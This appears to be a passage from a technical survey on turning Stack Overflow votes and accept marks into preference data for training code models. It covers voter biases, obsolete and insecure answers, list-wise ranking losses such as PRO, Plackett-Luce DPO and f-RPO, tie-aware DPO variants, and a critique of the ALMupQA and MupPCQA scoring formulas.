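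*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) addresses the problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause (here an answer's early votes and position) but should affect the outcome (its later votes) only through that cause. The paper used how soon the answer arrived and whether it came first, second or later. On the network's English, Super User and mathematics sites, ordinary regression had underestimated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overestimated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The method depends on an assumption that nobody can test and that could fail, since a hasty answer might lose later votes because it is worse.

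Position bias pushes a model towards whichever valid answer got ahead first. It could explain the unequal votes for the two identical httplib2 answers in Krueger's thread. Burghardt and colleagues (2019) suggest that sites should first show answers in random order with their scores hidden, but this can't correct votes already cast. A developer could subtract an estimate of the position effect from old votes, but Dev and colleagues found that these effects differ in size between communities.

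### Whether early answers win

Stanford's time rule is based on the idea that earlier posts gain votes because they have been up longer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes the same mechanical advantage on Stack Overflow, for both votes and acceptance. The paper treats accept marks, bounties and votes as separate signals.

The evidence is mixed on whether faster answers are more likely to be accepted. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) reports that the accepted answer is often the fastest of several good-enough ones. But *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) unexpectedly found that accepted answers were slow to arrive. In its 2016 data, the median time was 2.77 hours to a first answer and 4.47 hours to the eventually accepted answer. Arrival order also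 had little effect in its regressions, which included page position.

Reddit provides more direct evidence of a gap between votes and quality. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) used a language model to rate comments in mental-health forums. Comments from the first half hour were rated lower than those from the next half hour, but earlier comments still tended to get more upvotes. Those forums differ a great deal from Stack Overflow, where readers return to the same answers for years.

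This bias favours quick solutions over valid ones that took longer to write. Stanford's rule removes the advantage but also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better. Comparing answers only within a question holds the question's topic, difficulty and date constant, but the answers can still differ in age. In the bounty data of *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, for example, 7,103 answers that won a bounty (reputation points offered for a good answer) are compared only with 16,395 other answers to the same questions.

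### The author's reputation

Stack Overflow shows each author's reputation points and badges beside the answer. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* found that the author's reputation was among the strongest predictors of acceptance. That could be a bias, or people with high reputations may simply write better answers.

Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had answered before to separate the two explanations, because answering a widely viewed question earns more reputation without making the author more skilled. On the three sites they studied, the reputation score itself had little effect on votes, but gold badges, the rarest kind, had a large effect, 1.6 to 2.2 times the estimate from ordinary regression. The result for reputation scores fits with the 2016 study by Burghardt and colleagues, in which those scores hardly affected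 voters' or askers' choices.

A reward model given only the text, without the badges, can still learn what badge-holders' answers have in common, such as a layout or a favourite library, and reward other answers for it. Scores also depend on activity as well as skill. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* concludes that the site's scoring favours men because they contribute more, not because their answers are better. Developers could limit the effect of badges by pairing answers whose authors had similar badges at the time.

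### Outdated answers

An answer keeps its votes even after its code stops working. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched data up to August 2017 for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They found 52,177 answers with such comments. Of a random sample of 669 that they checked by hand, 167 were false alarms, so the search was right about 75% of the time. The search finds only answers that drew such a comment, so it can't show what share of all answers are obsolete.

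In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so many of the answers were probably already out of date when posted. Even a recent answer may therefore contain outdated code. Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the collection, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had moved the accept mark. Users updated only 20.5% of obsolete answers, and they took 118 days on average to react.

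Zhang and colleagues distinguish legacy answers, which still work for people on an older version, from invalid answers, which no longer work. The accepted `urllib` answer is a legacy answer. Its early voters may have been right, but their votes still push a model towards the older code. Most obsolete answers had become obsolete because languages, libraries or frameworks had changed, and questions tagged node.js, ajax, android or objective-c were among the most affected.

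Old votes can be excluded with a cutoff date or given less weight over time, as in the ranking method SeAdpra. Suppose a vote loses half its weight every three years and all 586 votes for the `urllib` answer are nine years old. They would then count as 73, still far more than the 12 votes for the Requests answer. A fast enough decay would reverse the order, but it would also penalise old answers that still work. ALMupQA instead retrieves related posts and gives them to the model when it answers. Version labels would address the cause more directly by recording which readers each answer suits. Stack Overflow's developers told Zhang and colleagues that they were interested in generating such labels.

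### Insecure answers

Code can also do what the asker wanted and still be insecure. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for Java code on Stack Overflow that used security functions and appeared in more than one near-identical copy. They labelled it by hand, using criteria such as whether a program accepts any server's certificate without checking it, and found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

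The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. The researchers fairly conclude that users cannot rely on votes to identify secure answers, but the rest of the data doesn't support the preference for insecure code that the means suggest. A test that compares ranks instead of means found no sign that a typical insecure answer outscored a typical secure one (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap. Random-number generation, with about 2% of the posts, was the only category with a significant difference in score, with means of 21 and 1.

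Accept marks were no better. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure, or 45%, the same share as among all the answers. "Trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, did a little better: 71 of their 208 answers were insecure, or 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72.)

The largest group of insecure copies shows why people like such answers. A Java program refuses to connect because the server's certificate fails a check, and the suggested code turns the check off. The connection then works, so the answer solves the problem as asked, but an attacker can impersonate the server. The group had 32 answers. Askers accepted 13, and 25 had no warning in either the answer or its comments.

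On this evidence, votes don't reliably push a model towards insecure code, but they don't push it away either. The comparison is across questions, while preference pairs come from answers to the same question, so we can't tell from it how often an insecure answer would win a pair. Insecure code also had more copies per group (3.8 against 3.0), so a model would see it more often in supervised fine-tuning. Limiting answers by date would remove some old advice, but users kept recommending MD5, a broken method for fingerprinting data, long after its weaknesses were public, and answers about it peaked in 2014. Developers need a separate security check before they mark an answer as the preferred one in a pair.

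### The case for using votes anyway

Developers don't have to pay for votes as labels, and the votes come from many people, some of whom had the same problem and ran the code. The data don't show which voters did so, but a reader with a broken program is more likely to notice a wrong answer than a paid annotator who only compares two texts.

Votes also appear to reward skill. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) found that people with more expertise in the skills a question called for got more upvotes and were more likely to write the top answer. The effect was strong for answers posted within 24 hours of the question, but for later answers it was insignificant in three of four models. Some of the effect could come from voters recognising well-known names, but that is less likely to explain all of it because reputation scores had a weak effect in other studies.

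The Mechanical Turk experiment also suggests that people agree to a fair extent about the text of answers once the effect of position is removed. When the researchers averaged each answer's popularity over all its positions, much the same answers were the most popular whether workers saw two answers or eight, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. The 2016 study suggests that votes may be a better standard than accept marks, since voters relied less on shortcuts and needed some reputation before they could vote.

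These are reasons to use votes as weak evidence, but none of these studies tested whether the losing answers worked.

### Fewer questions about current software

Stack Overflow now produces very little new data of this kind. New questions fell by more than 99%, from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 new questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. Techzine attributes the fall to AI coding assistants, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, long before ChatGPT.

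The mix of questions has changed too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. The remaining questions may therefore have been more original, but the study period ended well before monthly totals reached their lowest point.

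The shortage is worse for preference data than for questions, because a preference pair needs at least two answers to the same question. If 45% of July's questions got two or more answers, as in Yang and colleagues' older and mostly Python sample, about 650 would be usable across all programming languages. With so few, a new library could go months without a single pair. Most of the available votes will still come from older threads, so a model trained on them will learn much more about which code people used to prefer than about which code they prefer now.

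The site's rules have also limited the kinds of question in the data. According to the 2016 study, moderation removed posts that were overly subjective or likely to start a discussion. Questions that openly ask which of several working libraries to choose are therefore probably rarer in the older data than in programmers' daily work.

Dev and colleagues used a 2017 copy of the network's data, under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 3.0. *Do we want to unpin the accepted answer from the top?*, a discussion on the network's gaming site, is under version 4.0. Both versions allow broad reuse but require users to credit the author and release adapted material under the same licence. A data set that reprints answers can meet these conditions by keeping names and links with the posts, but a model trained on it doesn't normally credit anyone when it writes similar code.

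## Ranking a whole list of answers at once

Developers often limit how many preference pairs they draw from each question, so they use only part of what a question page contains. Since 2023, several research groups have instead trained models on whole rankings with a list-wise loss, a training objective computed on all the ranked answers to a question together.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person can rank five answers faster than they can label all ten pairs. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information, because it treats labels from a single judgement as separate observations. On Stack Overflow, sorting a thread by vote score already produces a ranked list, so nobody has to rank the answers by hand.

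### Choosing the best of what remains

Most of these methods use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best answer from the whole list, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one answer is left. The chance of picking an answer at each step is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers still available. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the steps:

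$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{r_i}}.$$

Suppose the `urllib.request` answer has a score of 2.0, Requests has 1.2 and the broken `open` line has 0. The chance that `urllib.request` comes first is 7.39/(7.39 + 3.32 + 1), or 63%. The chance that Requests then beats the `open` line is 3.32/(3.32 + 1), or 77%. Multiplying the two gives this ranking a probability of about 48%. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

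As with pairs, only the differences between scores matter in the Plackett-Luce formula. List-wise models that use it therefore can't learn an absolute scale of reward, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that they do.

### Preference Ranking Optimization

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea directly to a language model. Its method, PRO, has no separate reward model in its basic form. PRO scores each answer by the average log-probability that the language model gives to the answer's tokens, so long answers don't rank lower merely because they are long. Unlike DPO, PRO doesn't compare these probabilities with those of a reference model.

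Training on one ranked list works as follows:

1. The model scores every answer in the list.
2. The loss compares the top answer with all the others and falls as the top answer's share of the total rises.
3. The procedure drops the top answer, compares the next one with those below it, and repeats this until one answer is left. Adding up these losses gives the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability.
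4. A supervised fine-tuning loss on the top answer keeps the text fluent. Its weight is 0.05 for a list of two, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five, so longer lists put more emphasis on imitating the winner.

Song and colleagues noticed that this treats a near-equal answer and a terrible one as the same kind of negative example, so they added a temperature that adjusts each comparison using a reward model's scores. As the reward of the lower answer approaches that of the higher one, the comparison's downward push on the lower answer shrinks to zero. This protects a valid answer only if the reward model scores it almost as highly as the higher one.

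### What PRO gained from longer lists

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, each of which comes with two ranked replies. Song and colleagues made lists of three by adding a reply from either ChatGPT or Alpaca, a weak model. One reward model sorted the longer lists, and a different one graded the results. The table shows the average grades on a scale of 0 to 100.

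| Training lists | Fine-tuning on the top reply | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two replies | 48.83 | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| With a reply from Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
| With a reply from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

PRO beat DPO by 2.6 points on the original data, which contained only pairs, so that lead must come from something other than the use of lists, such as PRO's extra fine-tuning loss. DPO was slightly ahead with the Alpaca lists, and PRO led by 3.87 points with the ChatGPT lists.

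Much of the improvement from longer lists came from having better text to imitate. Adding ChatGPT's replies raised PRO by 12.6 points, but it raised simple fine-tuning on the top reply, which uses no ranking loss, by 15 points.

In a second, more direct test of the ranking, Song and colleagues removed all of the ranking loss except the first comparison, between the top reply and all the others. The grade fell by 0.61 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.22 on the ChatGPT lists. With three replies, the removed part compares second and third place, so knowing which of the two losing replies was better added very little.

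Removing either the temperature or the fine-tuning loss alone changed the grade by at most 1 point on the lists of three. Removing both lowered it from 58.72 to 32.33 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 43.16 on the ChatGPT lists. Song and colleagues believe the temperature keeps training from penalizing replies that are nearly as good as the best one. If so, the drop suggests that treating every lower-ranked answer as bad is harmful. But PRO has no reference model, so without these two parts it had little left to keep its text coherent.

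Lists of up to five replies generally gave better results, but the type of reply mattered. Adding more than one extra reply from Alpaca helped little, while adding more ChatGPT replies kept helping. In lists of four, adding one reply from Alpaca and one from the even weaker model Curie worked better than adding two from Alpaca. The researchers conclude that varied bad examples teach a model what to avoid. This supports including clearly worse answers, without requiring a strict order among good ones.

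These were general conversations, not programming questions, though other researchers have since run PRO on Stack Exchange answers.

### Other ways to use the list

The Plackett-Luce form of DPO keeps PRO's series of choices but replaces its score with DPO's, which compares each answer with the reference model. The constant *Z* cancels at every step, as it does for pairs. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses this version to train models on ranked descriptions of videos.

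*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first choice, so it ranks one answer above the rest but doesn't rank the rest against each other.

RRHF, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, returns to comparing pairs of answers within the list. It adds a penalty only when the model gives a lower-ranked answer a higher average log-probability than a higher-ranked one. It also includes a separate fine-tuning loss on the best answer.

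LiPO, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024, borrows from research on search engines. Its main version also compares pairs, but gives more weight to those whose labels differ widely and that involve answers near the top of the model's own ranking. Two answers with the same label don't form a pair, so LiPO can avoid training the model to prefer one of two equally good answers, provided the labels mark them as equal.

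### Three valid answers in a strict order

Suppose `urllib.request`, Requests and httplib2 all work, and the data rank them in that order, but the model gives them equal scores. Under Plackett-Luce, `urllib.request` has a one-in-three chance of coming first, and Requests then has a one-in-two chance of coming second. So the ranking has a probability of 1/6, and the loss is log 6, about 1.79.

The gradient shows how the loss would change if a score rose slightly, and training moves each score in the opposite direction. Each answer's gradient is the sum of its chances of being picked at the steps where it was available, minus 1 if it won one of them:

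- For `urllib.request`, 1/3 − 1 = −2/3.
- For Requests, 1/3 + 1/2 − 1 = −1/6.
- For httplib2, 1/3 + 1/2 = +5/6.

Training therefore raises `urllib.request` a lot and Requests a little, and it lowers httplib2 more than it raises either of the others. The httplib2 answer loses at both steps, and the ranking doesn't record that it works. The broken `open` line would get the same gradient if it were in third place with the same score.

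The effect grows with the length of the list. With nine equally scored answers, the gradient is −0.89 for the top-ranked answer and +1.83 for the last. If many people had ranked the three libraries and disagreed, the gradients could cancel, because each answer's average gradient over all six possible orders is zero. Sorting a Stack Overflow thread by votes gives only one order, so the gradients don't cancel.

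The other methods divide the gradient differently among the answers. The table leaves out PRO's temperature and all fine-tuning losses. A negative gradient means training raises the answer's score.

| Use of the ranking | `urllib.request` | Requests | httplib2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, all choices | −2/3 | −1/6 | +5/6 |
| First choice only (*STAIF*) | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| All three pairs (DPO, added together) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
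| Penalty for a wrong order (RRHF) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RRHF does the least damage here because it doesn't treat equal scores as contradicting the ranking. Training on only the first choice lowers the score of httplib2 less than training on the full ranking does, but it also lowers the score of Requests, which the full ranking raises.

### Two copies of one answer

Lists also create a problem when two answers contain the same solution. Suppose a reader has no preference between Requests and httplib2, and picks each half the time. Equal scores predict this correctly. Now add a second httplib2 answer with the same line of code, as in Krueger's thread. The reader is still indifferent between the two solutions, so they would choose Requests half the time and each httplib2 answer a quarter of the time. But with three equal scores, Plackett-Luce predicts a third for each answer.

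Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. It comes from the model's assumption that the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the list. In reality, people who choose a copy would mostly have chosen the original without it.

No set of scores can fix this. A model trained only on the reader's first choices would make Requests twice as strong as either copy, a gap of 0.69 in score, and so predict that Requests beats a single httplib2 answer 67% of the time. The true figure is 50%. If the reader ranks all three answers and always puts the copies next to each other, training on the full rankings makes Requests too weak instead. The best fit makes it 0.78 times as strong as each copy and predicts that it will come first only 28% of the time. Training on pairs would avoid this particular error, because every pair splits 50–50 and the scores come out equal.

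*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) allows ties between identical responses. The two httplib2 answers contain the same code but different explanations, so a rule for identical text would not treat them as tied. A developer would have to compare the code and merge the copies before building the list.

### Letting answers tie

People often call a tie when they have the option. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare PRO's replies with the preferred replies in the data set. The annotators called 56.25% of the comparisons ties, while PRO won 22.5% and lost 21.25%. These percentages fit a sample of 80, with 18 wins and 17 losses. GPT-4 judged the same samples and called only 4.37% of them ties.

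Training data tend to hide such ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Two answers explain that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the version of the data prepared for training labels one as preferred and the other as rejected.

DPO pushes such a pair apart even if the model already scores both answers equally. Two statistical models from before the era of language models offer an alternative by adding a tie as a third outcome. Writing *d* for the difference between the two scores, the Rao-Kupper model (1967) gives

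$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}}.$$

The Rao-Kupper model adds a threshold α to Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't detect very small differences, so an answer must be better by a clear margin to win. The probability of a tie is one minus the sum of the two answers' chances of winning.

Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

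$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu\, e^{-d/2}}.$$

Here ν sets how common ties are. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two possible winners.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO, with settings that make equally good answers tie half the time. With the earlier scores of 2.0 for `urllib.request` and 1.2 for Requests, Bradley-Terry gives `urllib.request` a 69% chance of winning and Requests 31%. Rao-Kupper gives `urllib.request` 43%, Requests 13% and a tie 44%. Davidson gives `urllib.request` 36%, Requests 16% and a tie 48%.

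Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls the two answers' scores together, and has no effect on them if they are already equal. These are DPO scores, so equal scores mean that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is the same as in the reference model, not that the probabilities are equal. If the reference model wrote `urllib.request` ten times as often as Requests, a perfectly learned tie would preserve that imbalance.

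### What happened when researchers added ties

The same researchers tested their methods on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The larger translation test used about 16,000 pairs of each type.

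Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one answer still labelled as the winner, made the results worse. This supports the common practice of discarding close pairs, which Llama 3's developers followed. Adding tied pairs did not have this effect when training used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. The language models trained this way performed about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

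In a test on new translations, DPO trained only on clear pairs, with ties discarded, tended to strongly prefer one or the other of two tied translations. At β = 0.1, the score gaps for tied pairs averaged 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of ties correctly identified under the Rao-Kupper rule from 33.1% to 71.7%, but lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87.1% to 74.5%.

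When a developer leaves out pairs of answers that hardly differ, the model still favors one answer over the other in such pairs, because it applies what it learned from pairs with a clear winner.

Guo and colleagues use the same Rao-Kupper idea with a smaller threshold. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, up to 30% of them ties, and report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO. Their main test set of 1,500 pairs had no ties, so it doesn't test how the models treated equal answers.

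Tied answers also aren't necessarily valid. Two translations can tie because both are poor, and two programs can tie because neither runs. Both models handle pairs, not lists, but Haldar and colleagues cite work by Henderson (2025) that extends Plackett-Luce to rankings with ties.

### Ranking by divergence

Haldar and colleagues replace the series of choices with a comparison between two collections of answers, one of winners and one of losers. The top answer in a list appears only among the winners, the last appears only among the losers, and the rest appear in both. The method, f-RPO, trains the model to tell the two collections apart. The *f* refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

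The weights depend on rank. An answer counts more as a winner the more answers it has below it, and a loser counts more the further it is below the winner. In the version based on a divergence called reverse KL, the loss for one list is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \rho(i)\Big[e^{-r_i} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{k} q(j\mid i)\, r_j\Big],$$

where *k* is the number of answers, ρ(*i*) is the weight of the answer in place *i* as a winner, and *q*(*j* | *i*) is the weight of the answer in place *j* as its loser. The scores *r* are the same as in DPO.

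For the three valid URL answers, the reverse KL gradients at the start of training are −2/3, −1/9 and +7/9, almost the same as under Plackett-Luce. The httplib2 answer still gets the largest gradient, which pushes its score down. Under Plackett-Luce, that gradient would drop from 0.83 to 0.07 once the score was 3 points below the other two, but under reverse KL it would stay at 0.78. In a second version, based on a divergence called total variation, the gradient shrinks as the score falls.

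The paper proves that the ideal solution never scores a worse answer above a better one, assuming that each question has one true measure of quality and no exact ties. Those assumptions exclude the case where a Python 2 user and a Python 3 user need different answers.

The training data exclude close cases too. The researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback, had five model configurations of varying ability answer each one, and ranked the answers with a reward model. Of 3,854 complete lists, 444 contained an exact tie. The researchers removed these and every other list in which two neighbouring answers were less than 0.5 apart in reward, which they treated as too close to rank with confidence. This removed about 41% of the lists and left 2,279. Before filtering, the weakest model came last in about 80% of the lists, so last place was often easy to assign.

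The table shows how well Qwen2.5 models reproduced the order of held-out answers, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
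| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

f-RPO clearly improved the order on the two smaller models, and more modestly on the largest. It was less impressive at finding the best answer. On the 7B model, the total-variation version put the right answer first 28.4% of the time, compared with 29.3% before training and 30.5% for Plackett-Luce DPO.

Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's replies to 805 instructions with those of the same model before training. The total-variation version won 81.2% of the comparisons on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55.3% on Llama 8B. Plackett-Luce DPO won 56.5% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48.6% on Llama 8B, where it did slightly worse than the model before training. The comparison didn't include DPO on pairs, so we can't tell from it whether training on lists produced better replies than training on pairs.

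### How much signal the order adds

Defenders of strict rankings say that ranking the answers provides more information per question. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) states that a ranking of three or more answers is strictly more informative than any single pair from the same list. The order of five answers can carry up to 6.9 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a single pair.

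That is a strong argument against drawing one pair per question, as Askell and colleagues did, but a weaker one against using all the pairs, since the ten pairs from a list of five already determine the full order. Haldar and colleagues trained both forms of DPO on the same lists for the same number of steps, so their results can be compared directly. Plackett-Luce DPO improved the correlation by only 0.005 to 0.014, and on the 1.5B model the gain was about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Switching from Plackett-Luce to f-RPO, which also uses the whole list, made a much bigger difference.

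More answers per question helped in experiments by Haldar and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. But a longer list adds new answers as well as comparisons, so the gain may not come from the ranking, and PRO performed only slightly worse when Song and colleagues removed the order below first place. In both cases reward models had ranked most or all of the answers, so the experiments can't show how much signal an order based on votes contains. The order of three equally valid answers can carry up to 2.6 bits of information, but all of that information would reflect taste, circumstances or luck, such as which answer appeared first on the page.

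*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* treats the observed ranking as uncertain. That should limit the damage from a wrong order, but it doesn't identify which of the lower-ranked answers are valid. A developer who knew which answers were valid could compare each one only with the invalid answers, without ranking the valid ones against each other. For two valid answers and one invalid answer with equal scores, the gradients of the pairwise loss would be −1/2, −1/2 and +1, so training would raise the scores of both valid answers.

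## Combining the asker's choice, the votes and a model's score

A list-wise loss learns whatever order the developer gives it. ALMupQA, the method whose paper supplied the URL example, builds that order from the asker's choice, the readers' votes and a score from another model. Yang and colleagues presented it in 2024 and published a revised version, MupPCQA, at the COLING conference in January 2025. Both start from Code Llama-Instruct 7B, an open programming model from 2023, and both have three stages:

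1. Supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers adapts the model to Stack Overflow. The researchers used only accepted answers with more than 100 votes.
2. Preference training ranks all the answers to each question and applies a list-wise loss.
3. When the finished model gets a new question, a search program finds a similar old one and puts it in the prompt together with an answer.

The accepted `urllib` answer has 586 votes, so it qualifies for the first stage, where the model would learn to write code that fails in Python 3.

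### The data

To build their data set, StaCCQA, Yang and colleagues began with 757,702 question-answer pairs from Stack Exchange's public data, mostly tagged "python", of which 600,176 contained code. They then collected all the answers to each question up to August 2023, which produced 596,613 entries. They call these entries pairs in the text but count them as questions in the accompanying table.

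Filtering reduced these to 270,716. The researchers removed questions with titles of three tokens or fewer, answers without a code block, and questions with fewer than two answers. They also replaced links, images and other HTML tags with a placeholder, so an answer that relied on a link lost part of its content.

Nearly all of the reduction came from requiring at least two answers. According to the table, 325,780 questions had fewer than two, which leaves 270,833, or 117 more than the final count. The researchers may have excluded answers without code by that point. About 91% of the questions with at least two answers have between two and four, so most of the ranked lists are short.

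### Three scores for each answer

The method calculates a bias score, a vote score and a content score:

$$s_q = \frac{(v - v_a) - v_m}{v_\sigma}, \qquad s_u = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}, \qquad s_l = \prod_{t}\sigma(c_t).$$

Here *v* is the answer's votes and *v*ₐ is the accepted answer's votes. The other *v* terms are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the votes within the question.

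The bias score, *s*_q, is supposed to measure how far the asker's choice differs from what other users prefer. The vote score, *s*_u, is 1 for the most popular answer and 0 for the least popular.

The content score, *s*_l, is supposed to measure the quality of the text. Another model produces an output *c* for each token, the function σ converts each output to a number between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies these numbers together. Every extra token therefore lowers the score. If each token gets 0.9, a 20-token answer scores 0.12 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.

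The researchers probably didn't calculate the content score with the printed formula. Both papers attribute the score to reward models, and a reward model normally gives one number for a whole answer. In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues also plot content scores on an axis that reaches 10, but the printed formula can't give a value above 1.

### Why the accept mark doesn't affect the ranking

Neither paper tests the bias score on the URL example, but it is simple to calculate. The drawing shows votes for only three of the nine answers, so the table treats those three as the whole thread. The last three columns show the bias scores for each choice the asker could make.

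| Answer | Votes | Vote score | Bias score, `urllib` accepted | Bias score, `urllib.request` accepted | Bias score, Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `urllib.request` | 745 | 1.00 | −0.92 | −1.42 | 0.91 |
| `urllib` | 586 | 0.78 | −1.42 | −1.93 | 0.40 |
| Requests | 12 | 0.00 | −3.25 | −3.75 | −1.42 |

The answers rank in the same order in every column. Within a question, the formula subtracts the same two numbers from every answer's votes and divides by the same third number, so the result is the vote count on a different scale. Moving the accept mark shifts all three scores equally, so acceptance can't raise one answer above another in the ranking, although it does influence the first fine-tuning stage.

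The bias score doesn't measure disagreement between askers and voters either. Yang and colleagues calculated it for about 2,000 entries, found that most values were far from zero, and concluded that askers and other users differ considerably. But if a question has two answers with 100 and 50 votes, and the asker accepts the one with 100, the scores are −3 and −5 even though the asker and most voters prefer the same answer. The accepted answer's score is always minus the mean vote count divided by the standard deviation, whichever answer the other users prefer.

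Giving a bonus only to the accepted answer, like the extra point in Askell and colleagues' rule, would let the asker's choice change the order of the answers.

### One weighted sum

ALMupQA adds the scores together:

$$r = \alpha_1 s_q + \alpha_2 s_u + \alpha_3 s_l.$$

The paper doesn't give the weights. The bias score and the vote score both depend on the vote count, so the sum includes votes twice and content once.

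With equal weights, the accepted `urllib` answer leads the Requests answer by 1.82 on the bias score and 0.78 on the vote score, a total of 2.61 before rounding. The content score as printed can differ by at most 1 between answers, so it could never move Requests into second place. An unlimited reward-model score easily could, so it matters which version the researchers used.

When there are only two answers, the formulas also discard the size of the lead. The more popular answer always leads by 1 on the vote score and by 2 on the bias score, whether the counts are 745 and 12 or 2 and 1. If the counts are equal, both formulas divide by zero, and the papers don't explain how the researchers handled such ties.

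ALMupQA sorts the answers by *r* and trains on the order with the Plackett-Luce loss, as PRO does. It adds a fine-tuning loss on the answer with the highest *r*. For the URL question, the first stage teaches the model to imitate the `urllib` answer. If votes decide the order, the next stage teaches it to imitate the `urllib.request` answer and treats the Requests answer as the loser in every comparison.

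### Three rankings and a problem with signs

MupPCQA keeps the scores apart and makes a ranking from each. In round *i*, the answers from place *i* downwards compete, and the objective for one ranking is

$$O(i) = \frac{e^{m_i s_i}}{\sum_{k=i}^{n} e^{m_k s_k}},$$

where *m* is the trained model's own score for an answer and *s* is the bias, vote or content score. The method adds the values from the three rankings, multiplies the totals across rounds, and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. A further fine-tuning loss teaches the model to imitate the answer with the most votes.

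The bias ranking and the vote ranking have the same order, so votes still count twice. Adding the three values before taking the logarithm also means that a model is penalised little for fitting the content ranking poorly. If a model fits both vote-based rankings almost perfectly in some round but hardly fits the content ranking at all, the total is about 2 out of a possible 3, and the loss is small. Taking a separate logarithm for each ranking would penalise the poor fit heavily.

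A bigger problem is that *s* can be negative. Training is meant to increase the product of *m* and *s* for the top answer. When *s* is negative, the product grows as *m* falls, so the loss pushes the model away from the answer it should prefer. All three bias scores in the URL example are negative, so the bias ranking as printed lowers the model's score for `urllib.request` in the first round and raises its scores for the other two.

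The vote ranking has the right signs, but its last answer has a vote score of 0. This removes the model's score for that answer from the formula, so the vote ranking never lowers that score.

Suppose the model initially gives all three answers a score of 1. If we leave out the content ranking and the fine-tuning loss, one small training step raises the scores of `urllib.request`, `urllib` and Requests in the proportions 0.03, 0.15 and 0.36. Requests gains the most because it has the fewest votes. This would happen to help someone using Python 3, but a broken answer with 12 votes would gain just as much.

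The bias ranking would often be reversed. This would happen whenever the asker accepts the answer with the most votes and the average vote count is positive, because every bias score in the thread is then negative.

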